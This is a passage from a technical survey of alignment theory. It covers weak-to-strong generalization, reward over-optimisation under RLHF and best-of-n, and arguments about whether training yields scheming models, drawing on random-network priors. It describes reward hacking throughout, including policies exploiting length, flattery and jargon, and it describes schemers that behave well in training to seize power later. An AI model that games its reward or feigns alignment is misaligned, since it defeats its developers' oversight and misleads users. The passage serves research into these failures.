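Other theorists object that models with fixed features omit the most important process, feature learning. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a linear convolutional network that supervises a two-layer ReLU one. Each input contains noise and signals of varying difficulty, and the student learns its features by gradient descent on the weak model's labels. Oliveira and Paquette note that early stopping also helps this student when data are abundant, so the early-stopping part of the fixed-feature theory may carry over.

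*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) criticises earlier theories for assuming a difference between weak and strong features without deriving it from training, and the convolutional model for having no pretraining and little resemblance to a language model. Its student is a larger two-layer network with prior knowledge from pretraining, trained as a reward model on a weaker model's judgements. In this account, the weak supervision brings out features already latent in the student.

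*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges that Burns and colleagues also found weak-to-strong generalization when they froze the strong model's internal representations and trained only a linear layer on top. The effect therefore doesn't require learning new features during fine-tuning, and regression on fixed features describes that experiment well. But the features came from pretraining, so a theorist would have to measure the eigenvalues in the pretrained model instead of deriving them from random weights.

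In the other experiment, the student received examples with weak labels in its prompt, and its weights were not changed. For the largest students, this worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. Early stopping and ridge penalties limit changes to the weights, so they cannot directly explain a gain that occurs without such changes. The idea that weak labels indicate which of a model's abilities to use fits this result more naturally, but it does not yet provide a formula for how many wrong labels the model can tolerate.

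## The optimal policy as a stand-in for a policy trained on a flawed reward

Developers also supervise language models by scoring their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model like those in the previous section, and the language model, called the policy, learns to produce high-scoring answers. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The question is what happens to the true reward as the policy optimises the proxy harder.

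Theorists often study a policy trained on a flawed reward by replacing it with the optimal policy, whose formula appeared in the first section. For that policy, stronger optimisation does no harm if the proxy's errors are Gaussian and unrelated to quality. It can do great harm if the errors favour particular bad answers, and trained models have behaved more like the second case. But a policy in training can stay far from the optimal one for a very long time.

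### The tilted policy

Let r(y) be the proxy reward for an answer y to some prompt. A policy π gives each answer a probability π(y), and its KL divergence from the reference policy is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The usual objective is the expected proxy reward minus b times this divergence, so a small b permits strong optimisation. To derive the formula for the best policy, in which the first section wrote k for b, define

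π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b)/Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = b log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + b log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

b log Z − b Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference policy "tilted" towards high rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one gets a probability of 73% under π* at b = 1 and 98% at b = 0.25. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer, so developers have to approach the optimum by training.

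The formula also shows how the true reward V changes. Let s = 1/b measure the strength of optimisation. As s grows, the log-probability of each answer changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, and so

dE[V]/ds = Cov(V, r),

where the covariance is over the answers that the tilted policy gives at that strength. The true reward rises as long as better answers tend to score higher among the answers the policy currently gives. If the proxy equals the true reward, the covariance is a variance and cannot be negative, so stronger optimisation never hurts.

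### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose that the true reward of the reference policy's answers is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy adds an independent Gaussian error X with variance v. Tilting multiplies the probability density by exp(V/b) · exp(X/b), so V and X remain independent. The density of V becomes proportional to

exp(−V²/2 + V/b),

which is a Gaussian with mean 1/b and the same variance as before. In the same way, the mean error rises to v/b. With b = 0.5 and v = 3, the proxy reward rises by 8, of which 2 is true reward and 6 is error. A developer who trusted the proxy would overestimate the gain by a factor of four, but the gain is real, and lowering b always increases it.

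This policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is (1 + v)/(2b²), so the true reward can also be written as √(2 KL/(1 + v)). A noisier proxy therefore yields less true reward at the same divergence.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as b shrinks to zero. A tail is light if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast.

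If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a policy can raise the average error substantially with little divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1, so that only one in a billion of the reference policy's answers has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average error by about 15 at a divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 answers, it produces the same rise at a divergence of 0.0003. With a Gaussian error of the same variance, that rise would require a divergence of 150.

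The average true reward barely changes in this example, because at a divergence of 0.0003 no policy can change the average of a Gaussian true reward with variance 1 by more than about 0.024, whether or not the errors are independent. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The proxy reward can be made arbitrarily high while the policy stays almost indistinguishable from the reference policy and the answers are no better. The tilted formula fails here because Z is infinite.

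If a language model's answers have a maximum length, it can give only finitely many, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, though they could look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring sequence from this search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of over 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, but it gave no sign that these models have heavy tails.

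### Errors that favour particular answers

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Reward models learn from a limited set of comparisons, and strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in that set. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how superficial features such as length, flattery and an authoritative tone can then dominate the score. The errors are large for particular answers, which are often bad.

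*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) has the smallest example of this. The reference policy gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a "hack" 2% of the time, with true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives the true reward a weight of 0.6 and a spurious feature a weight of 0.4. The hack has so much of the spurious feature that it scores highest, with a proxy reward of 0.64 against 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the mediocre one.

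| Penalty b | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Hack | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

When the penalty is strong, the policy mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and both rewards rise. As the penalty weakens, the mediocre answers run out, and the policy can raise the proxy further only by replacing good answers with the hack. The true reward peaks near b = 0.035, where the covariance between the two rewards changes sign. It then falls below its starting value at about b = 0.008 and ends at 0.4. A developer who checked the proxy on the reference policy's answers would have found that it correlates positively with quality.

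Even a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality can fail. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is Gaussian with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for middling answers, with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it has a Gaussian error with variance 4. The most overrated middling answers outscore the excellent ones, so strong optimisation selects them. At b = 0.25 the true reward is 0.72, compared with 4 if the error were independent, and it never exceeds 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who select answers above a score threshold instead of tilting, give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1 there too.)

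The tilted formula has also suggested a remedy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a distribution, which could come from several reward models that disagree. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and an imagined adversary may shift it at a cost of b per unit of divergence, the cautious score is

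μ − σ²/(2b).

If the reward models agreed on the good answer but their scores for the hack had a standard deviation of 0.1, the hack's score at b = 0.1 would fall from 0.64 to 0.59, below the good answer's 0.62. The correction grows as the penalty weakens, which is when the policy would otherwise favor the hack. This caution comes from the adversary rather than from the formula for the optimum, since a Bayesian reading of the same objective adds σ²/(2b) instead of subtracting it. The remedy also works only if the reward models disagree about the hack, and Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that they can share the same failures.

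### Choosing the best of n answers

A developer can optimise against a proxy without training the policy at all, by drawing n answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score. This best-of-n policy is solvable too. Let F(y) be the probability that a random answer scores lower than y, and suppose that no two answers tie. The chance that y beats n − 1 others is F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n draws, so

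π_n(y) = n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ π_ref(y).

The divergence is the average of log(n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹) under the new policy. For the best of n answers, −log F(y) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

In the Gaussian case, true reward again rises by 1/(1 + v) times any gain in proxy reward, so the comparison with tilting depends only on how efficiently each method raises the proxy reward. The table uses v = 1.

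| n | KL divergence | True reward, best of n | True reward, tilted policy at the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.02 | 3.16 |

Best-of-n does slightly worse because the tilted policy, by construction, has the highest proxy reward possible at a given divergence. Getting from 2.29 to 3.02 takes 60 times as many answers, so best-of-n takes a lot of compute long before its policy becomes extreme.

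The two methods differ more when the proxy gives a bad answer the highest score. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so it is as likely to choose a bad answer that scores 0.02 above the rest as one that scores 20 above. In the example with three answers, its true reward peaks at 0.844 for n = 4 and falls to 0.466 for n = 100. The tilted policy reaches 0.862 because a small gap in proxy score has little effect until the penalty is very weak. But best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely as before, so a single enormous error in the proxy does less damage.

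This limit does not make best-of-n safe against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues analyse a similar method, which keeps any answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, but grows without bound if the error's tail is light enough.

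### The rise and fall in trained models

The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion weights define the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n. The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed

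d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants. They chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

The Gaussian model predicts a gold reward of d√(2/(1 + v)), which is the form both formulas take when β is zero. The proxy reward also rises roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues similarly suggest reading the difference between its slope and α as the effect of selecting for independent noise. They point out that such noise alone cannot make the gold reward fall. The solvable model therefore explains the initial slope but not the decline, which is what worries safety researchers. The example with three answers has the right shape, but anyone can produce that shape by choosing suitable numbers.

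Kwa and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian model's independence assumption fails, since the reward models they tested had light tails. They concede that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, which would also account for the fall. Under either explanation, the tilted formula still holds but the simple model of the error is wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for often taking the proxy as given, without asking how far a policy can move before the preference data no longer support the proxy. Its own model treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

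Later experiments have found the same pattern under other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the rate at which GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

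*Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics (lists of grading criteria). In a medical task, the gold score on questions unlike the training data peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72% and the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that the true reward of a legal reasoning model fell almost from the start of training. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions went from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Under the tilted policy, the true reward can fall without first rising if it is negatively correlated with the proxy at the start.

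However, the divergences logged in that experiment are hard to reconcile with the theory. The value at step 45 was 0.007, and a divergence of that size between two distributions over whole answers can change the probability of a correct answer by at most 6 percentage points. The logged figure may be an average per token, or the test may have used only each model's most likely answer, and a small shift in probabilities can change which answer that is. Using a measured divergence in the formulas above requires knowing how the experimenters computed it.

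### Whether training reaches the optimum

All of these comparisons treat the trained policy as optimal, but the results of Gao and colleagues show that theirs was not. At a given divergence, reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward less than best-of-n did. The tilted policy has the highest proxy reward available at its divergence, so the policies that reinforcement learning passed through cannot have been tilted policies for any value of b. Most of these runs had no KL penalty, so nothing constrained them to follow the tilted policies. Adding a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward there. For the gold reward, the penalty was equivalent to stopping early, because it only kept the policy from moving as far.

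Other experiments also suggest that divergence is a poor summary of what training has done. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests a method that rewards varied output instead of penalising departures from the reference policy. Under this method, divergence grew steadily in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights without immediate collapse, but a model with 2.8 billion weights showed severe over-optimisation at similar values. Training with a KL penalty remained stable, even at a larger step size.

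Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse the path of training itself. Part of their theory concerns a tabular policy, which has one free parameter θ_y for each answer and turns these parameters into probabilities with a softmax. Without a penalty, gradient flow on the expected reward gives

dθ_y/dt = π(y)(r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Tilting more and more strongly would instead raise each θ_y in proportion to r(y). The extra factor π(y) means that training learns slowly about answers the policy rarely gives.

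Training is also slow when likely answers have similar scores. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and the reward model correctly prefers the better one by a margin g. Solving the equation shows that the better answer reaches a probability of 90% at time 6.64/g, or 6.64 for a margin of 1 and 664 for a margin of 0.01. Reward models with these two margins both rank the answers perfectly, and without a penalty they have the same optimal policy. Rescaling the rewards does not always help, because a reward model may use most of its range on answers the policy hardly ever gives.

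For language models that generate text one token at a time, Razin and colleagues prove that raising any reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order σ^(−2/3), where σ² is the variance of the proxy reward over the initial policy's answers, averaged over prompts. For tabular policies, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly raises it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores a single good answer much higher than all the others.

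They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion weights, again using a large reward model as the true reward. One proxy ranked all answers correctly but compressed the differences between their rewards. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly, although all the rewards had been put on the same scale. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own answers. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward, but with longer training the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner and could reverse.

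### The direction of pressure

One can reply that the optimum still shows the direction in which training moves the policy, even if the policy never reaches it. Razin and colleagues similarly distinguish a reward model's accuracy, which determines whether raising the proxy also raises the true reward, from its variance, which determines how quickly the policy moves. On this view, the tilted policy shows whether raising the proxy also raises the true reward, but explaining how quickly the policy moves requires a theory of training.

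The equations for the tabular policy partly support this reply. Under gradient flow, the true reward changes at the rate

Σ π(y)² (r(y) − r̄)(V(y) − V̄),

where V̄ is the current average true reward. This is the covariance from the tilted policy with an extra factor π(y) in each term. If the answers that matter are all about equally common, the two expressions have the same sign, and the optimum is a good guide to whether more training will help.

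The reply fails when the hack is rare, as in the example with three answers. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the hack, and tilting favours it over the good answer from the start. Gradient flow at first favours the good answer, because it is common and scores above the average. Its probability rises to 94% by time 100, while the hack's falls from 2% to about 0.9%. The true reward is then 0.88, higher than the tilted policy reaches at any penalty, and it continues to climb towards 0.9. The hack eventually takes over, but only after a time of roughly 30,000. Anyone who stopped training before then would see the proxy working and could not tell from the true reward that the optimal policy fails.

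Actual training estimates the gradient from sampled answers, so an answer that is never sampled contributes nothing to that estimate. A language model's answers also share weights, unlike a tabular policy's, so rewarding one long or flattering answer makes others more likely, including some that the reference policy almost never gave. The optimum is therefore most informative about flaws that already show in many of the reference policy's answers, such as a reward for length. Predicting a rare exploit also requires the kernel between answers, which determines how much training on common answers raises the exploit's probability.

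## Randomly sampled networks in arguments about scheming

Two models can earn the same high reward for different reasons. One model's goal may be what its designers reward, while the other, a schemer, behaves well only to gain power later. Because both earn the same reward, which kind training produces depends on its inductive bias. One way to study that bias is to replace the trained network with a random one, drawing weights at random until a draw fits the training data. This method predicts the behavior of small trained classifiers well, and it shows that counting the functions that fit the data does not reliably predict which one training finds. It has not shown whether schemers are likely, because nobody has measured how much of the space of weights schemers occupy.

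### The counting argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) sorts the models that would score well in training into four classes. A "training saint" pursues the thing its designers reward, such as gold coins collected during an episode (one run of the task). The second class pursues something that closely tracks the coins, and the third pursues reward for its own sake. A schemer pursues a goal beyond the episode and earns reward as a means to it. The first three classes need fairly specific goals, but a very wide range of long-term goals could motivate a schemer, provided that scheming serves them. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so on this argument training will probably select a schemer.

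The conclusion follows if training is about equally likely to select any individual model that scores well. Carlsmith calls this version the strict counting argument and doubts the assumption, because the classes differ in ways that may matter to training. He compares the argument to guessing what type of restaurant someone ate at by counting the restaurants of each type in the area, without knowing which food the person likes. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it. He concedes that this version is informal and unprincipled.

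He also gives a reason why even a very lopsided count might not matter. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the ratio, and a large training run has far more steps than that. But this only works if something in training favours non-schemers. Both kinds of model score well by assumption, so the advantage has to come from a small difference in reward, such as reward lost to the extra reasoning that scheming requires, or from the inductive bias.

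### The simplicity argument

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, measures a model's simplicity by the length of the program needed to write out its algorithm. In his toy analysis, all the models have the same knowledge of the world and procedure for pursuing goals, and differ only in their goals. A non-schemer's goal has to match the reward, but a schemer can have whichever long-term goal is shortest to write down. If training favours short programs, it therefore favours schemers.

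Carlsmith thinks a schemer's simpler goal probably saves very few parameters. Any capable model already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only needs to point to one of them. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit pointer is enough to pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the shortest possible pointer saves at most about 50 of perhaps a trillion parameters, compared with a model whose pointer is of average length.

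Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. It is a negligible share of the network's capacity, but if every extra bit halves the probability that training finds a model, saving 50 bits makes a model 2^50 (about 10^15) times as likely. The argument therefore depends on the rate at which training penalises complexity as well as on a definition of simplicity. Carlsmith cites research on random networks by Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues as evidence of a bias towards simplicity, though he has not looked into it in depth.

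### A network drawn at random

Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. This is the function's share of the space of weights, or its volume. Now draw weights repeatedly and keep only the draws that fit a training set S. Among these, a function that fits S has probability

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the probability that a random draw fits, and a function that does not fit has probability zero. This is Bayes' rule with P(f) as the prior. The data rule functions out, but they do not change the relative odds of the functions that remain, so the whole inductive bias is present before training.

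For most real tasks, random draws would almost never fit the data, so researchers use the limit of infinite width. The output of a wide random network is a sum of many small, independent contributions, one from each neuron in the last hidden layer. Its outputs at any set of inputs therefore follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the random network a Gaussian process. The kernel of this process is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. (This kernel is not the NTK.)

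Suppose the outputs at two inputs have mean zero and correlation ρ, and the sign of each output determines its class. If the first output is positive, the second is positive with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This probability is 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 86% for a correlation of 0.9. With more training points, the same conditioning makes a labelling of the test inputs likely if it gives similar inputs the same class.

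### Seven binary inputs

The smallest useful example is a perceptron, a single-neuron network, with seven input bits and no bias term. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 Boolean functions.

With probability 1/128, the randomly sampled perceptron outputs 0 on every input. This happens exactly when none of its seven weights is positive. A positive weight would make the perceptron output 1 when only that weight's bit is on, and if no weight is positive, no sum of weights is positive either. Seven random signs are all negative with probability 1/2⁷, or 1/128. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, prove a more general result, which requires only that the distribution of weights stay the same when any weight changes sign.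 The number of inputs that the perceptron maps to 1 is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 127. Only one function maps no inputs to 1, so that function has the full probability of 1/128.

If all Boolean functions were equally likely, the all-zero function would have a probability of 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. That comparison is a little unfair, because a perceptron cannot compute most of these functions. Each input other than zero defines a plane in the space of weights, where w·x = 0, and crossing a plane changes the output at that input. These planes form the resonance arrangement, which *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) defines as having one plane for every non-empty subset of the inputs. The planes divide the space into regions, one for each function the perceptron can compute. *Root Cones and the Resonance Arrangement* (Gutekunst,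 Mészáros and Petersen, 2019) lists 347,326,352 regions for seven inputs. Random weights still make the all-zero function 2.7 million times as likely as it would be if each of these functions had an equal chance.

The table compares four functions, all of which take only a few words to describe. The last column assumes that each weight is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1.

| Function | All Boolean functions equally likely | All computable functions equally likely | Random weights |
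|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3 × 10^−39 | 3 × 10^−9 | 1/128 |
| 1 if any bit is on | 3 × 10^−39 | 3 × 10^−9 | 1/128 |
| Copy the first bit | 3 × 10^−39 | 3 × 10^−9 | 1/645,120 |
| 1 only if all bits are on | 3 × 10^−39 | 0 | 0 |

To copy the first bit, the perceptron needs a positive first weight that exceeds the combined size of six negative ones. This happens with probability 1/128 · 1/5,040. If the weights instead follow a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, the probability is 1/8,192, nearly 80 times as high. The first two rows do not depend on the choice of distribution.

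The perceptron also provides a small example of the counting argument. Suppose the seventh bit is a switch that is always off in training, and the training set contains all 64 inputs with the switch off, each labelled 0. Fitting them requires the first six weights to be negative and leaves the seventh free. The perceptron can compute 244,158 functions that fit the training set. Only one of them always outputs 0 when the switch is on, so counting functions puts the probability of some misbehaviour at 99.9996%. With random weights the probability is 50%, because misbehaviour depends only on the sign of the seventh weight.

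Gradient descent from random starting weights also gives 50%. The switch is off in every training example, so the seventh weight keeps its starting value. But if training starts from zero weights, the seventh weight stays at zero and the perceptron never misbehaves. Random sampling therefore predicts the outcome only if training starts from the same distribution of weights.

### How closely sampling matches training

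Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran the main test on larger networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and stopping as soon as it classified all of them correctly. They did this a million times from different random weights and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. They then drew a million labellings from the corresponding Gaussian process.

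Of the 2^100 possible labellings, the same few tens made up 90% of the probability for both the trained networks and the Gaussian process. The two probabilities of a given labelling were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The NTK is meant to describe gradient descent, but the labellings it produced covered only 65.8% of the trained networks.

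The agreement is impressive, but the 913 matching probabilities are not 913 independent pieces of evidence. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a whole labelling is therefore roughly a product of one error rate per image, so the two methods mainly had to agree on which of the 100 images are hard.

Correlations were also strong for pictures of clothing, and somewhat weaker for film reviews and a small set of radar measurements. These experiments included convolutional and recurrent networks and several optimisers. Training still differed from random sampling in some ways. For example, its results depended on batch size (the number of examples per step), which a random draw of weights doesn't have. With the Adam optimiser, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error on digits from 1.13%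 to 2.67%.

The match was much weaker when the experimenters randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks' average error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and the labellings found by both methods accounted for only 24.3% of the trained networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues explain that sampling should predict training when the volumes of competing functions differ by many orders of magnitude, because other influences on training then hardly matter. With noisy labels, the volumes differ less. Nobody knows whether schemers and non-schemers differ enough in volume for the approximation to hold.

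In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) returned to functions of seven bits, this time with ten-layer networks. They weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by increasing the scale of the starting weights, and the trained networks then did worse on simple targets. Larger starting weights can also change how a network trains (see the section on kernels), so this result alone does not show that the prior was responsible. But they also predicted how complex the learned functions would be by multiplying the prior by the probability that a function fits the training data. For a function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, the probability of fitting m random examples is about (1 − ε)^m, which is 0.1% for an error of 10% and 64 examples. The predictions were good for several targets and amounts of data.

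### What to count

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack the counting argument by applying the same reasoning to overfitting. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers on other problems. By this reasoning, the network should have failed on new problems, but it generalised. Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on test data, and these networks lay close to good ones in weight space.

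Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later forum post, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one randomly picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a random radius, or its midpoint. The columns of the perceptron table differ for the same reason, but the last one is better justified, because training starts from random weights.

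Defenders of the counting argument replied that they never meant to count functions. Some count programs, represented as infinite strings of bits. A fraction 2^−L of these strings start with any given L-bit program, so this count favours short programs and largely coincides with the simplicity argument. Others count settings of a network's parameters, which avoids the objection about overfitting. Functions that generalise can take up most of the volume of parameter space even if they are a tiny minority of all functions.

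The reply also requires a defender to show that more settings of a network's weights are compatible with scheming than with sainthood. The same claim about goals is fairly obvious, but this one isn't, and the critics point out that it is empirical and could be false. One defender agreed that a Gaussian process is the right kind of prior for such a count, but warned that its low-level properties are hard to connect to something like deception. Nobody appears to have done the calculation.

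The perceptron with a switch supports part of each side's case. Estimating the risk by counting functions exaggerated it enormously, as Belrose and Pope would expect, but the risk was still one half under random weights. Success on overfitting doesn't settle whether networks would scheme, because overfitting shows up as poor performance on ordinary test data, where a schemer would do well.

Belrose and Pope also argue that known inductive biases count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on subtle evidence that it could get away with misbehaving. But a useful language model must also respond sharply to small changes, such as the addition of "not" to an instruction. The bias may make scheming harder to learn, but it cannot rule out abrupt changes that training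 favours for other reasons.

### Large volume and simplicity

Random-network research offers the simplicity argument some support, because functions with large volume are simple. Suppose a function has probability p. At most 1/p functions can be at least as probable, since probabilities add up to 1. A program that ranks all functions by probability can therefore identify this one by its rank, which takes about log₂(1/p) bits. If K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c the length of the ranking program, then

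K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, or equivalently P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

For the all-zero function, the rank takes at most seven bits. The inequality sets only an upper limit on volume, so it does not imply that simple functions have large volume. In the table, the function that outputs 1 only if all bits are on is about as easy to write down as the one that outputs 1 if any bit is on, but its volume is zero. "Always 1" is also easy to write down but has zero volume, because the perceptron outputs 0 when every bit is off. Larger networks can compute these functions, but they need not give every short program a large volume either.

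Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues point out that the inequality would hold even if all functions were equally likely, so it cannot show that a network has any bias. They also cite a statistical result that most of the probability lies fairly close to the limit, but this describes typical random draws. It doesn't guarantee that a particular simple function, such as one that implements a schemer with a short goal, has a large volume.

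Scheming is also a class of functions, so its probability depends on how many there are as well as on how simple each one is. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K while the volume of each shrinks roughly as 2^−K, so simple and complex functions have similar total volumes before training. A modest change in the strength of this simplicity bias can reverse which class is more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2^20 schemers for every non-schemer and that each schemer takes 30 more bits to describe. If each extra bit halves a function's volume, schemers have about a thousandth of the non-schemers' total volume, but if it takes two bits to halve the volume, they have 32 times as much.

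None of this research establishes how complex a schemer is. A schemer is defined by its motive, but the experiments define a function by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so a schemer and a saint that behave alike on all those inputs count as the same function. Comparing their volumes would require specifying what a schemer does when it could defect safely, and including those situations among the inputs. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2025) showed that whether anyone can detect such a hidden deviation, even in theory, depends on the assumed class of functions. Description length has a similar problem, because a goal that needs a long description from scratch may need only a short one for a model that already has the relevant concept.

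### Features, order and rewards

The objection that fixed features miss what networks learn applies to the Gaussian process, but less directly to randomly sampled finite networks, whose features can depend on the labels they have to fit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that training probably adds feature learning to the prior's bias, and they suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from the optimiser's biases.

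A random draw must also fit all the data at once, regardless of order, whereas developers train a language model in stages and may not return to earlier data. Suppose a linear model with two weights starts from zero and trains to completion on one example at a time. Example A has input (1, 0) and label 1, and example B has input (1, 1) and label 0. Training on A and then B gives weights (0.5, −0.5), and the reverse order gives (1, 0). Only (1, −1) fits both examples, so a random draw that fits the data must have those weights, but neither order of training reaches them.

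The order in which a model learns things matters for scheming because a model can scheme only once it understands that it is in training. If it already has a goal close to the intended one by then, later training may do little to change that goal. Carlsmith considers what would follow if this history didn't matter and training strongly favoured simple goals. Training a model to get gold coins should then produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximising the amount of hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He finds such predictions implausible, partly because he doubts that the history can be ignored.

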